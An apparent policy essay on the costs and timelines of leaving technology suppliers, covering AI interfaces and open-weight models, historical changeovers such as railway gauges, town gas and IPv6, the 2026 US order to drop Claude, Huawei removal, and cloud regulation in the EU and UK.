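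*Measuring the Benefits of Mobile Number Portability* (Sean Lyons, 2006), an international comparison, found that letting customers keep their phone numbers when they changed carriers increased switching and reduced prices where the transfer took no more than about five days. It found no such effect where the transfer took longer.

Many AI suppliers accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced for its chat models, so a programmer can often switch a program to another supplier by changing a few lines. Tools also have a shared interface, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and OpenAI and Google adopted the following year. The owner of a tool, such as an appointments system, writes a small program called an MCP server, which lists the available actions and the information each one needs. The AI application passes this list to its model and sends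 the model's requests to the server.

The saving from a shared interface such as MCP grows with the number of applications and tools. A hospital with four AI applications and 25 tools might need 4 × 25 = 100 separate connectors without a shared interface. With MCP it needs 29 programs, one for each application and each tool.

| Shared interface | What the user can take along | What stays behind |
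|---|---|---|
| Number portability | The phone number | The contract, and a handset locked to the old network |
| Common request format | The program's connection to a model | Fine-tuned models, and features that only one supplier offers |
| MCP | Connections to tools | The agent's stored memory, if the supplier does not export it, and the permissions set in one cloud's access system |

Neither AI interface makes two models behave alike. Our hospital could connect a new model to its appointments system in an hour and still need weeks to find out whether the model books the right appointments.

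Permissions can tie a hospital to a cloud provider even when the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) describe a service launched in October 2026 that lets Google Cloud customers use Claude. Anthropic runs the models, but Google's access system controls who may use them, and Google's marketplace handles billing. A hospital that later wanted to buy Claude directly could keep its model and prompts but would have to set up access and billing again.

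A shared interface can also become locked in. The first version of MCP had no standard way to check whether a user was authorised to use a tool. Its developers added one in March 2025, when the protocol was only four months old and fairly few programs relied on it. A similar change in ten years might require thousands of organisations to update their tools. Anthropic can change its own interface more easily. It released a new version on 21 October 2026, with instructions for customers on how to switch to it.

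Who controls a shared interface also affects how easy it is to switch. Anthropic gave MCP to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025, which makes it harder for one company to steer the protocol. But one company can still own the tools people use to build connections. In May 2026 Anthropic bought Stainless, which generates MCP servers and connection software and whose customers had included OpenAI and Google (This Week in Claude, *Karpathy joins Anthropic, Stainless acquired, Glasswing update*, 2026).

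### Second suppliers

IBM chose an Intel processor for its first personal computer, launched in 1981, but did not want to depend on one manufacturer. In 1982 Intel agreed to let AMD make chips based on Intel's designs. Computer makers could then buy from either company, and the same software would run on both companies' chips.

The arrangement broke down over the 386 processor, which Intel launched in 1985. Intel refused to give AMD the design. AMD took the dispute to arbitration and developed a compatible chip, but did not start selling it until March 1991. So buyers moving to the new generation of chips had no second supplier for more than five years.

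Around 2000, Intel was promoting Itanium, a 64-bit processor with a new design that ran existing PC software poorly. In 2003 AMD released 64-bit processors that ran this software well, and Intel adopted AMD's extension of the x86 standard the following year. Users could move to 64-bit processors without abandoning their programs. They remained tied to x86, but Intel and AMD now had to compete for their business.

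Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer AI users a similar alternative. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated how far they trail the best publicly available closed models by finding when a closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

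Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so the private results may be a better guide for a buyer with unusual work, and the buyer's own tests would be better still.

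For much ordinary work, a lag of a few months doesn't matter. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) concludes that both open-weight and closed models can handle tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. In September, it found that the best open-weight model scored three points below the best closed one and cost 60% as much. Our hospital's message classifier could run well on last year's model.

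Closed models still handled most of the work on OpenRouter in late 2025, although they cost much more than open ones. One reason is that models from different laboratories are less interchangeable than Intel and AMD chips were. AMD's chips ran the same software as Intel's, but a hospital that switches from Claude to Kimi has to adjust its prompts and repeat its tests, as it would if it switched to ChatGPT.

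The parallel with AMD is closer once the hospital has adopted an open-weight model. Several companies can host the same model, so the hospital can change hosts and keep its prompts and most of its test results. It should still run some checks, because hosts sometimes compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which can change its answers.

Running the model on its own machines would free the hospital from hosts, but it would be expensive. A model with a trillion parameters, about the size of the largest open-weight ones, takes up 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter needs one byte. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the hospital would need at least 13 of them to hold the model. At $40,000 each, the chips would cost $520,000, not counting servers, electricity or engineers. A smaller model would be far cheaper and might be good enough for sorting messages.

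The future supply of open-weight models is uncertain too, as supply was for AMD's customers in 1985. A laboratory that has released one model's weights can keep the next closed. Governments can also intervene. Mozilla reports that the US government debated banning open-weight models in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. An organisation barred from using Chinese models has a weaker alternative, since the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure.

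Open-weight models can help customers who never switch to them. If a hospital has tested one on its own work, its current supplier knows that a large price rise could lead it to switch.

### Joint changeover

Some standards are worth leaving only if others leave at the same time. Suppose ten hospitals are considering a common record format. Changing costs each one £100,000, and each gains £20,000 for every other hospital that uses the new format. If all ten change, each gains £180,000 and comes out £80,000 ahead. But the first to change alone loses £100,000. The general condition is:

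gain per other user × number of other users > cost of changing

Here a hospital needs at least six others, so an agreement among seven is enough. The remaining three will then want to follow.

Most railways in the American South had laid their rails 5 feet apart since the 1830s, while the rest of the country had largely settled on 4 feet 8½ inches. Where the two widths met, workers had to move freight between trains or lift wagons onto different wheels. A few southern lines with many northern connections changed early, including the Illinois Central's southern line in 1881, which left the others more isolated.

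In February 1886 the remaining companies agreed to change together at the end of May. They chose 4 feet 9 inches, close enough to the standard for trains to run on both. In the weeks before, workers removed many of the old spikes and hammered in new ones three inches closer to the opposite rail. On 31 May and 1 June they pulled out the remaining spikes, moved one rail over and fixed it in place. Workshops adjusted the wheels of locomotives and wagons. The companies converted about 13,000 miles of track in two days, and each paid to convert its own.

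The railways in the American South that changed their track gauge together in 1886 already belonged to a cartel that set freight rates and divided up traffic. Daniel Gross (2020), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, argues that the cartel may have made the change possible. He found that freight moved from steamships to railways afterwards, but prices did not fall and total shipments did not rise, so the railways kept much of the gain.

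Britain's move to natural gas was much larger. British homes had used town gas, mostly made from coal, since the early 19th century. Natural gas from the North Sea began to arrive in 1967. It contained about twice as much energy and burned differently, so almost every cooker, heater and boiler needed new parts. Between 1967 and 1977 the industry converted more than 13 million customers and about 40 million appliances.

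Districts did not all have to convert on the same date, because neighbouring districts could use different gases as long as valves kept them apart. The industry first ran a trial on Canvey Island in Essex. In each district, staff listed the appliances in every home and ordered parts, then changed the gas and sent fitters from house to house. Because the industry was entirely state-owned, it could count savings in one place against costs in another. It spent around £600 million, or about £45 a customer. Households paid nothing directly for the standard conversion, but the industry had to recover its costs through gas bills.

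The internet's move to a new address standard had no such owner. The existing standard, IPv4, dates from 1981 and allows about 4.3 billion addresses. In December 1995, engineers published a replacement, IPv6, that allows vastly more. Thirty years later, a little under half of Google's users reached it over IPv6.

IPv4 and IPv6 cannot communicate directly, so a company that adopts IPv6 usually has to keep IPv4 as well to reach everybody else. It pays for the change immediately but gets most of the benefit only after others have switched. Network address translation, a converter that lets a whole household or office share one IPv4 address, further reduced the pressure to switch by making the address shortage bearable for decades.

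IPv6 adoption has been faster where staying on IPv4 costs money. Mobile networks with millions of new phones to connect would have had to buy scarce IPv4 addresses, and several moved to IPv6 early. In February 2024, Amazon's cloud began charging half a cent an hour for each public IPv4 address, or about $44 a year. The charge is trivial for a company with ten addresses, but one with 100,000 would pay about $4.4 million a year.

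An earlier change was much quicker. On 1 January 1983, the ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, replaced its original protocol with the one that became IPv4. The network had only about 400 computers, and the US Defense Department, which paid for it, could disconnect anyone who was not ready, a power nobody had over the internet by 1995.

When a supplier retires an AI model, all its customers must leave it by the same date, but this does very little to coordinate them, because each chooses a new model separately and pays for its own tests. If several hospitals wanted their agents to share a format for memory or permissions, they would have to agree on it themselves, or a large buyer would have to organise the move.

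A standard's age is a poor predictor of how long it will take to replace. Town gas was about ten times as old as IPv4 was when their replacements began, yet Britain replaced it within a decade, while IPv4 is still in use.

| Old standard or arrangement | Age when the change began | Duration of the change | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC power supply in the US | About 10 years | About 20 years for AC to take over; some DC supply lasted until 2007 | Rotary converters |
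| US mobile numbers tied to one network | 20 years | 6 months to extend portability nationwide | A shared database and a legal duty to offer portability |
| Intel's 386 without a competing AMD version | 5 years | No change of standard needed | AMD's compatible chip |
| Southern railway gauge | About 55 years | 2 days, after about 4 months of preparation | A common date, and a cartel that shared the gains |
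| British town gas | About 155 years | 10 years | One state-owned industry that converted district by district |
| IPv4 internet addresses | 14 years | Over 30 years and unfinished | Running both standards at once, with no common date |

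## Replacing a supplier by government order

Britain replaced town gas within a decade because the state owned the whole gas industry. Governments have also ordered organisations to drop a particular supplier, as the US did with Anthropic's Claude in 2026 and the US and Britain did earlier with telephone equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. When a government orders the change, the date of the decision to leave is known, so the time taken to leave is easier to measure than in an ordinary market.

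### How the Pentagon came to depend on Claude

The US Defense Department began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to the court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Late that year, Anthropic became the first AI company cleared for the department's classified networks, as Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports.

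The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records much of what followed. In March 2025 the department started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. One was Palantir, a data-analysis company whose Maven Smart System helps the military sort and analyse intelligence. In July the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

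By February 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be working on the classified networks. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the department's talks with Anthropic, later said the department had been "solely reliant on one model" and that this was a mistake regardless of the dispute. It had gone from having no approved model to depending on one in about 15 months.

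The government had other suppliers in OpenAI, Google and xAI, which all held defence contracts and had agreed to any lawful use of their models. But a model needs separate approval to run on a classified network, which is slow to get. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance took 18 months of vetting. xAI became the second company approved for classified work only in the week of the order to drop Claude, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026).

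### The dispute and the orders

In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military staff access to AI models for unclassified work. The department wanted the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. The department replied that law and policy already covered both uses, and that a supplier should not decide how the military uses a lawful tool.

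On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Defense Department and similar agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. He also said Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months. On 5 March, the department's chief information officer told its branches to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September.

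### Agencies that stopped within days

Civilian agencies had no phase-out period, and several cut off Claude almost at once. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of the order. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access four days later, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of that week. The health department had already announced that it would disable Claude when its staff received instructions on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

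These agencies could leave quickly because they were prepared to go without the service. Exit time measures how long it takes to stop using a product completely, whether or not it has been replaced. Our hospital could switch off its booking agent in a minute, but its receptionists would then have to book every appointment by hand.

Contractors also moved quickly. Ten start-ups in one investor's portfolio stopped using Claude for defence work and began replacing it within days, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) report in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* that the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on a single model supplier for any part of its work. Other contractors had more trouble, and their trade associations told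 the court that workflows had been "thrown into disarray" and that companies were having to re-engineer what they sold to the government.

### Forecasts and outcome

Early estimates of the time needed to replace Claude on the classified networks were three months or more. The table shows what happened.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the order | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 0 | Trump and Hegseth announce the ban |
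| 8 June | 101 | The department is still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI |
| 27 August | 181 | The six months end |
| 10 September | 195 | Michael says that about 90% has moved |
| 5 October | 220 | The BBC reports that the department has stopped using Claude |

The June entry comes from Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Michael's estimate appears in Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) summarises the BBC's report in Korean.

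The exit took a little over seven months, about a fifth longer than Trump had allowed. That overrun was small compared with the Veterans Administration's mainframe conversion in the 1970s, which took more than twice as long as planned. The early estimates were correct as a minimum, but a planner who relied on three months would have allowed less than half the time needed.

It is unclear whether Michael's 90% refers to systems, users or tasks. He also said that all the work on Maven and Palantir's other software had moved "months ago". If so, Maven probably changed models by early July, about four months after the order, and the last of the other systems followed about three months later.

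Michael had a reason to present the move as going well. Even if he was right about Maven, the department was still using Claude until its last system moved, so seven months is the safer figure for planning.

### What caused the delay

The department did not explain why it missed the deadline, according to Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026). The BBC attributed the delay to Claude's presence in several systems. The other evidence points to five causes but can't show how many weeks each added.

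Each replacement had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months". OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the ban, but more than three months later the department was still testing its models. Unclassified work was slow too. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil only on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Removing Claude can't explain that delay, because talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil had failed.

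A source close to Palantir said that replacing one model with another was simple. Everything built around the model was harder to change, and staff had to disconnect each use of Claude separately. But having Palantir run the software between the model and many of its users may have saved time, because the company could make some changes once for all of them.

The department is now less dependent on any one model, but it still depends on Palantir. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Replacing Maven would probably take much longer than replacing a model inside it.

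**Retraining.** People who had used Claude for months knew which prompts worked badly and which answers to check. Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. The heaviest users had the most to relearn because they had customised their workflows the most. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok faster, but he was defending his own policy and gave no test results.

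Trump and Hegseth issued their orders on the eve of the war with Iran, when Claude was already part of military systems. Unlike a civilian agency using a chat tool, the department could not go without those systems while it tested new ones. It had to keep Claude running until a replacement worked, so any delay in approval prolonged the exit.

An office that expected a settlement to end the ban had little reason to start an expensive migration early, and there were signs that one might come. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, "I think we are very close here". In April, White House officials held talks with the company about its new model, Mythos. News reports from around then, cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, said that the National Security Agency had begun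 deploying Mythos. The agency is part of the Defense Department, so one part of the department was apparently adopting an Anthropic model while others were removing one. As late as 3 September, a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the ban after comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

The way the department used Claude made it easier to replace in one respect. Kahn described it as closer to a chatbot than to an agent acting on its own, and said it had no connection to weapons. Agents are harder to replace because staff have to test whole tasks, so the same order could take longer to carry out in a few years.

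### The court rulings

Anthropic challenged the ban in two courts, because the department had used two different laws.

| Date in 2026 | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Suspends the orders | |
| 8 April | | Refuses to suspend the designation under the second law |
| 27 August | Rules the orders unlawful | |
| 25 September | | Upholds the designation, by two votes to one |
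| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had denied it a fair process. The appeals court majority in Washington rejected the retaliation claim and found it reasonable to treat Anthropic's restrictions as a risk to military operations, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also found that the restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion" (Deutscher, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon’s Claude ban*, 2026). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

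The department finished the seven-month move partly by choice. The original orders had no force from 26 March, and Lin had left the department free to change suppliers, though the designation under the second law still stood. Even a final victory for Anthropic would not bring Claude back, because neither court can make the department buy it.

### Huawei equipment in telephone networks

American and British officials had worried for years that the Chinese government could use Huawei's equipment to spy on telephone networks or disrupt them, which Huawei denied. The largest American networks used little of the equipment, but many small rural companies had bought it because it was cheap.

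In March 2020, Congress passed a law to pay smaller phone companies for replacing equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, required companies that received federal telephone subsidies to remove the equipment. Congress provided $1.9 billion that December. By July 2022, the FCC had approved costs of $4.98 billion, so it could pay most companies only about 40% of their approved costs.

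Each company had a year from its first payment to finish the work, and could ask for extensions. In May 2024 the head of the FCC told Congress that about 40% of the companies could not finish without more money. Congress covered the $3.08 billion shortfall in December 2024, 57 months after passing the law. The work was still unfinished then, and the funding gap had been the main obstacle for many companies.

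Britain set a longer deadline and left the companies to pay. In January 2020 the government limited Huawei to 35% of the outer parts of 5G networks and gave operators three years to remove it from the core, the central systems that route calls and data. In July, after American sanctions on Huawei's chip supply changed its assessment, the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered them to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. It estimated that its decisions that year would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. BT, the largest operator, estimated its own cost at about £500 million.

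The government later moved the deadline for the core from January to December 2023, but BT still missed it. The final deadline is a year away.

| Order | What had to be replaced | Time allowed | Time taken | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, civilian agencies | Mostly access to a chat tool, often with no immediate replacement | None | Hours to days in several agencies | The agencies, partly through lost service |
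| Claude, Defense Department | One model in several classified systems | 6 months | About 7 months | The department |
| Huawei, core of British networks | Central systems at a small number of sites | 3 years, later almost 4 | More than 3 years and 11 months at BT | The operators |
| Huawei, British 5G networks | Radio equipment at thousands of sites | About 7½ years | Deadline at the end of 2027 | The operators |
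| Huawei and ZTE, small American networks | Whole networks, many of them rural | 1 year from the first payment, with extensions | More than 57 months from the law | The government, which at first covered about 40% for most companies |

### Why the hardware took years

A technician can copy an approved model to many servers, but a crew has to visit every telephone mast. A rough formula for the time is:

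exit time = preparation + (number of sites × weeks per site) / number of crews

Suppose an operator has to replace equipment on 3,000 masts, each mast takes a crew two weeks, and the operator can hire 40 crews. The site work alone would take 150 weeks, or almost three years. Doubling the crews would halve this, but when a government gives every operator the same deadline, operators compete for the same crews and equipment. In the mountains, snow can also close sites for months.

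Replacement equipment has to work with the equipment that remains. Early 5G networks relied on 4G to set up each connection, and the two worked together most easily if they came from the same manufacturer. Removing Huawei's 5G equipment therefore often meant replacing its 4G equipment too. Customers also expected their phones to keep working, so operators had to install and test the new equipment before switching off the old.

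The longer British deadline let operators replace some equipment when it was due for renewal anyway, so they paid extra only for replacing the rest early. If a radio unit costs £20,000 and lasts ten years, an operator that removes it after three years loses £14,000 of remaining value, compared with £2,000 after nine years. The ban on new purchases took effect within six months, so the amount of equipment to remove stopped growing long before the final deadline.

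BT was delayed in the core network because it was hard to move live traffic between central systems without cutting off customers, a problem closer to the Pentagon's. The site-by-site costs do not explain this delay, since the core had far fewer locations.

### Ordinary buyers

An order shows how long an organisation takes to leave a supplier when it has no choice, but not whether leaving was worth the cost. The Defense Department could have been locked into Claude in February, in the sense used here, and still have left in seven months, because Trump and Hegseth did not decide by comparing costs with gains.

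The department also had advantages that our hospital would lack. Hegseth required Anthropic to keep providing its service during the transition, and Trump threatened criminal consequences if the company didn't help, though it had already offered to. OpenAI wanted the work enough to announce a deal the same day. A hospital whose supplier goes bankrupt might have no transition period, and competitors would be less eager to adapt their products for it. Small American phone companies were closer to the hospital's position, and a lack of money delayed them for years despite government support.

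In other ways, the switch would be easier for the hospital. It can buy several commercial models that already meet its security rules, and it would not be switching during a war. In Marshall's survey, only about a third of the companies that had replaced a model needed more than a month. Seven months is therefore a poor forecast for a typical company. It is more relevant to a bank or public agency that uses one approved model in many sensitive systems and would have to start the approval of a second from scratch.

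Lockheed's expectation of minimal disruption is probably the most useful evidence for an ordinary buyer, although it is only the company's own forecast. Lockheed had avoided relying on one model supplier before the order came, which did not require the state's power. The Defense Department had contracts with several suppliers, but had to do much of the approval and testing after it decided to switch.

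## When governance should intervene

Lockheed had prepared to change AI suppliers before the US government ordered contractors to drop Claude. A regulator or public buyer that wants to protect a whole market must similarly decide whether to act early or wait, usually before anyone knows how much harm lock-in will do. Acting early is cheaper but may prove unnecessary.

### Collingridge's dilemma

*The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) describes a dilemma of control. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the harm is clear, "control has become costly and slow". When Amazon began renting out servers in 2006, a common format for access rules would have been easy to adopt because few programs depended on existing formats, but no regulator could have shown that customers would need it.

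Collingridge argued that entrenchment, competition, long lead times and large scale make mature technologies hard to change. He advised decision-makers to choose options that they could correct later, and to keep the ability to change a technology after it had spread, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. For our hospital, his advice might mean signing a two-year contract with a right to export its records, even if a five-year contract without that right were slightly cheaper.

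A main criticism of Collingridge's dilemma is that its two sides, knowledge and control, are less closely linked than he implied. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that it is not a true dilemma, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* recommends considering knowledge and control separately. Neither knowledge nor control depends only on a technology's age. In 1980, the year Collingridge's book appeared, US government auditors published detailed figures on the cost of changing computer suppliers. Regulators therefore knew about this kind of lock-in long before cloud computing existed, although they could not know how large it would become. Control can also last a long time, as Britain's replacement of town gas showed.

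According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, risks have tended to be harder to manage when they depend on how people respond to an innovation, or when the technology's capabilities are broad and poorly defined. Both conditions apply to AI models. But a regulator can still foresee that a hospital may one day want to replace its AI agent, even without predicting everything the hospital will do with it.

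### When early correction pays

The dilemma can be turned into a calculation. Let *C* be the cost of correcting a problem now, *g* the yearly growth in that cost, and *r* the discount rate, which converts future costs into today's money. Suppose it will become clear after *T* years whether the correction is necessary, and the probability that it will be is *p*. The expected cost of waiting, in today's money, is:

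*p* × *C* × ((1 + *g*) / (1 + *r*))^*T*

Correcting now costs *C* whether or not it turns out to be necessary. It is cheaper than waiting when:

*p* > ((1 + *r*) / (1 + *g*))^*T*

A hypothetical health ministry could move its hospitals' AI agents to a shared format for permissions for £10 million today. The cost would grow by 50% a year as hospitals added agents. In two years, when the ministry will know whether it needs the format, the move would cost £22.5 million, or £20.4 million in today's money at a 5% discount rate. Moving now is cheaper on average if the probability of needing the format is above (1.05 / 1.5)², or 49%.

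The table gives this threshold for other growth rates and waiting times, with the discount rate still at 5%.

| Yearly growth in the cost of correction | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 91% | 87% | 79% |
| 50% | 70% | 49% | 34% | 17% |
| 100% | 53% | 28% | 14% | 4% |

If the cost grows more slowly than the discount rate, the threshold is above 100% and waiting is always cheaper. This could happen where AI reduces the work of rewriting software faster than organisations add more software.

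The cost of leaving a provider rarely grows at a constant rate. Our hospital's cost of leaving its cloud provider began at £300,000 and rose by £100,000 a year. It reached £500,000 after two years and £700,000 after four, so the threshold for early action was 66% in the first two years and 79% in the next two. The case for acting before gathering more evidence was strongest at the start, when the least money was at stake.

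The formula also assumes that an early correction will work. If the ministry has only a probability *q* of picking the right format, and a wrong choice means paying for the later correction as well, the threshold becomes the original one divided by *q*. With a 70% chance of choosing correctly, it rises from 49% to 70%. If the chance of choosing correctly is below 49%, the ministry should wait even if it is certain to need a format eventually.

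Harm during the wait lowers the threshold instead. Suppose that, if the format proves necessary, hospitals lose £3 million each year they go without it. Two years of losses are worth about £5.6 million today, which brings the original threshold down from 49% to 38%.

Calculating the total cost also leaves out who bears it. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling review Collingridge's work in light of later concerns about accountability and public involvement. With lock-in, customers bear most of the cost of waiting and suppliers bear much of the cost of early rules, so the two groups will tend to disagree about when to act even if they accept the same estimates.

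### Preserving exit and starting early

The ministry could instead require suppliers to let hospitals export their permissions in a documented form, which would be cheaper than moving every hospital now. Suppose this requirement costs £1 million and would halve the cost of a later move. The saving would be worth £10.2 million today, so the requirement is worth its cost if the probability of needing the move is above about 10%. If it cut the later cost by only a fifth, the threshold would be about 25%, half the threshold for moving every hospital now.

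A measure that depends on exporting files can fail if other suppliers can't use them. The ministry should therefore have someone load a real export into a competitor's system before relying on the measure.

So far the example assumes the ministry can act as soon as it knows there is a problem. Suppose instead the correction requires a law, which takes five years from proposal to effect. If the ministry waits two years before starting, the correction comes in year seven and costs £171 million, or £121 million in today's money. If it starts drafting now, the correction comes in year five and costs £76 million, or about £60 million today.

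The ministry can abandon the draft after two years if the evidence shows the law isn't needed, so starting now risks only the cost of two years' drafting and could save about £62 million. At a drafting cost of £1 million, starting now is worthwhile if the law has more than a 1.6% chance of being needed. Costs may not grow by 50% a year for seven years, but the reasoning also holds at lower rates, so a government can start preparing a law well before it has enough evidence to pass one.

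For a known deadline, the calculation is simpler:

latest start = date when leaving becomes costly − time the law takes

Our hospital becomes locked in just before the end of its second year. Work on a law that takes five years would have to start three years before the hospital signed its contract, while an exit clause only has to be ready by signing.

### The EU Data Act

The EU's Data Act, which covers cloud services and access to data from connected devices, is a good measure of how long such a law takes. A cloud customer can give two months' notice and then normally has 30 days to move. If that is technically impossible, the provider can extend the move to a maximum of seven months, and the customer can also ask for more time. From 12 January 2027, cloud providers may no longer charge for switching.

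| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February 2022 | The European Commission proposes the law | 0 |
| 27 June 2023 | Parliament and the member states agree on its content | 16 |
| 13 December 2023 | They sign the law | 22 |
| 11 January 2024 | It enters into force, and providers may charge no more than switching costs them | 23 |
| 12 September 2025 | Most of its duties begin | 43 |
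| 12 January 2027 | The ban on switching charges begins | 59 |

Almost two-thirds of this time passed after lawmakers had finished. A shorter transition would have saved more time than faster negotiations. But the law began to influence providers before its deadlines. Between January and March 2024, Google, AWS and Microsoft stopped charging departing customers to move their data.

Enforcement also took time. Germany's law empowering its telecoms regulator to enforce the Data Act took effect on 30 May 2026, more than eight months after most of the Act's duties began, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026).

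On 19 November 2025, ten weeks after most of the Act's duties began, the European Commission proposed amending it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendments would exempt some contracts signed on or before 12 September 2025 from most of the switching duties until those contracts end. The exemptions would cover services that the provider has largely adapted to the customer and services from small and medium-sized providers.

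According to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, the exemptions would not cover providers of basic infrastructure, and contract terms that violate the ban on switching charges would still be void. However, the member states' compromise text would expressly allow proportionate penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, so a customer could move its data for free but still pay a penalty for leaving.

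Two committees of the European Parliament want to delete the exemptions. According to Simmons & Simmons, they fear that providers would relabel standard services as custom-made, and that old contracts would keep customers tied to established providers for years. The first objection seems stronger, because the exemption depends on whether the provider adapted "the majority" of a service's features, and a provider has an incentive to count them in a way that qualifies its service.

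The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Parliament expects to agree on its own position in February 2027, and that the two sides can negotiate only after that. The ban on switching charges will therefore begin before the negotiations can finish. Even an amendment meant to simplify the law has taken 11 months to get halfway, which is a reason to write the first version carefully.

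### Britain's cloud inquiry

Britain instead used a competition inquiry. Computer Weekly's *The CMA anti trust investigation into AWS and Microsoft explained* describes how Ofcom, the communications regulator, studied the cloud market for 12 months and then referred it to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The dates of the CMA's investigation are from its *Cloud services market investigation*.

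| Date | Step | Months since the study began |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October 2022 | Ofcom begins its study | 0 |
| 5 October 2023 | Ofcom refers the market to the CMA | 12 |
| 31 July 2025 | The CMA publishes its final decision | 34 |
| 31 March 2026 | The CMA accepts voluntary commitments from AWS and Microsoft | 42 |
| 16 October 2026 | The CMA reports on its six-month review | 48 |
| Spring 2027 | The CMA plans another update | About 54 |

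British cloud spending was growing by nearly 30% a year when the CMA measured it. At that rate, it would have grown about two and a half times between the start of Ofcom's study and the voluntary commitments. If the cost of correcting the market grew equally fast, acting at the start would have been cheaper if the probability that the market would need correcting was above 47%.

The inquiry had recommended that the CMA consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would allow it to impose binding rules on them. The CMA's board chose voluntary commitments instead because it thought they would work sooner. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), the companies also agreed to lower their fees for customers who use several clouds, connect their data centres directly to rivals', and let customers and rivals request better links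 between services.

The CMA's board had a point about speed. An investigation into strategic market status can take nine months, and each binding rule then needs a separate process. If the CMA had opened one into cloud services on 31 March 2026, it might not have finished until the end of the year. By October, AWS and Microsoft had already dropped their fees for departing customers and begun to connect their data centres with others, starting with Google's, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*.

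Critics objected that the commitments lacked legal force. In *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*, Kirkwood (2026) quotes The Balanced Economy, a campaign group, as saying that voluntary commitments tend to be "overly general and difficult to enforce". She also notes that several of the commitments repeat duties in the EU's Data Act. If the companies already had to make these changes for European customers, extending them to Britain cost little, and the British commitments came quickly partly because the EU had already spent years producing its law.

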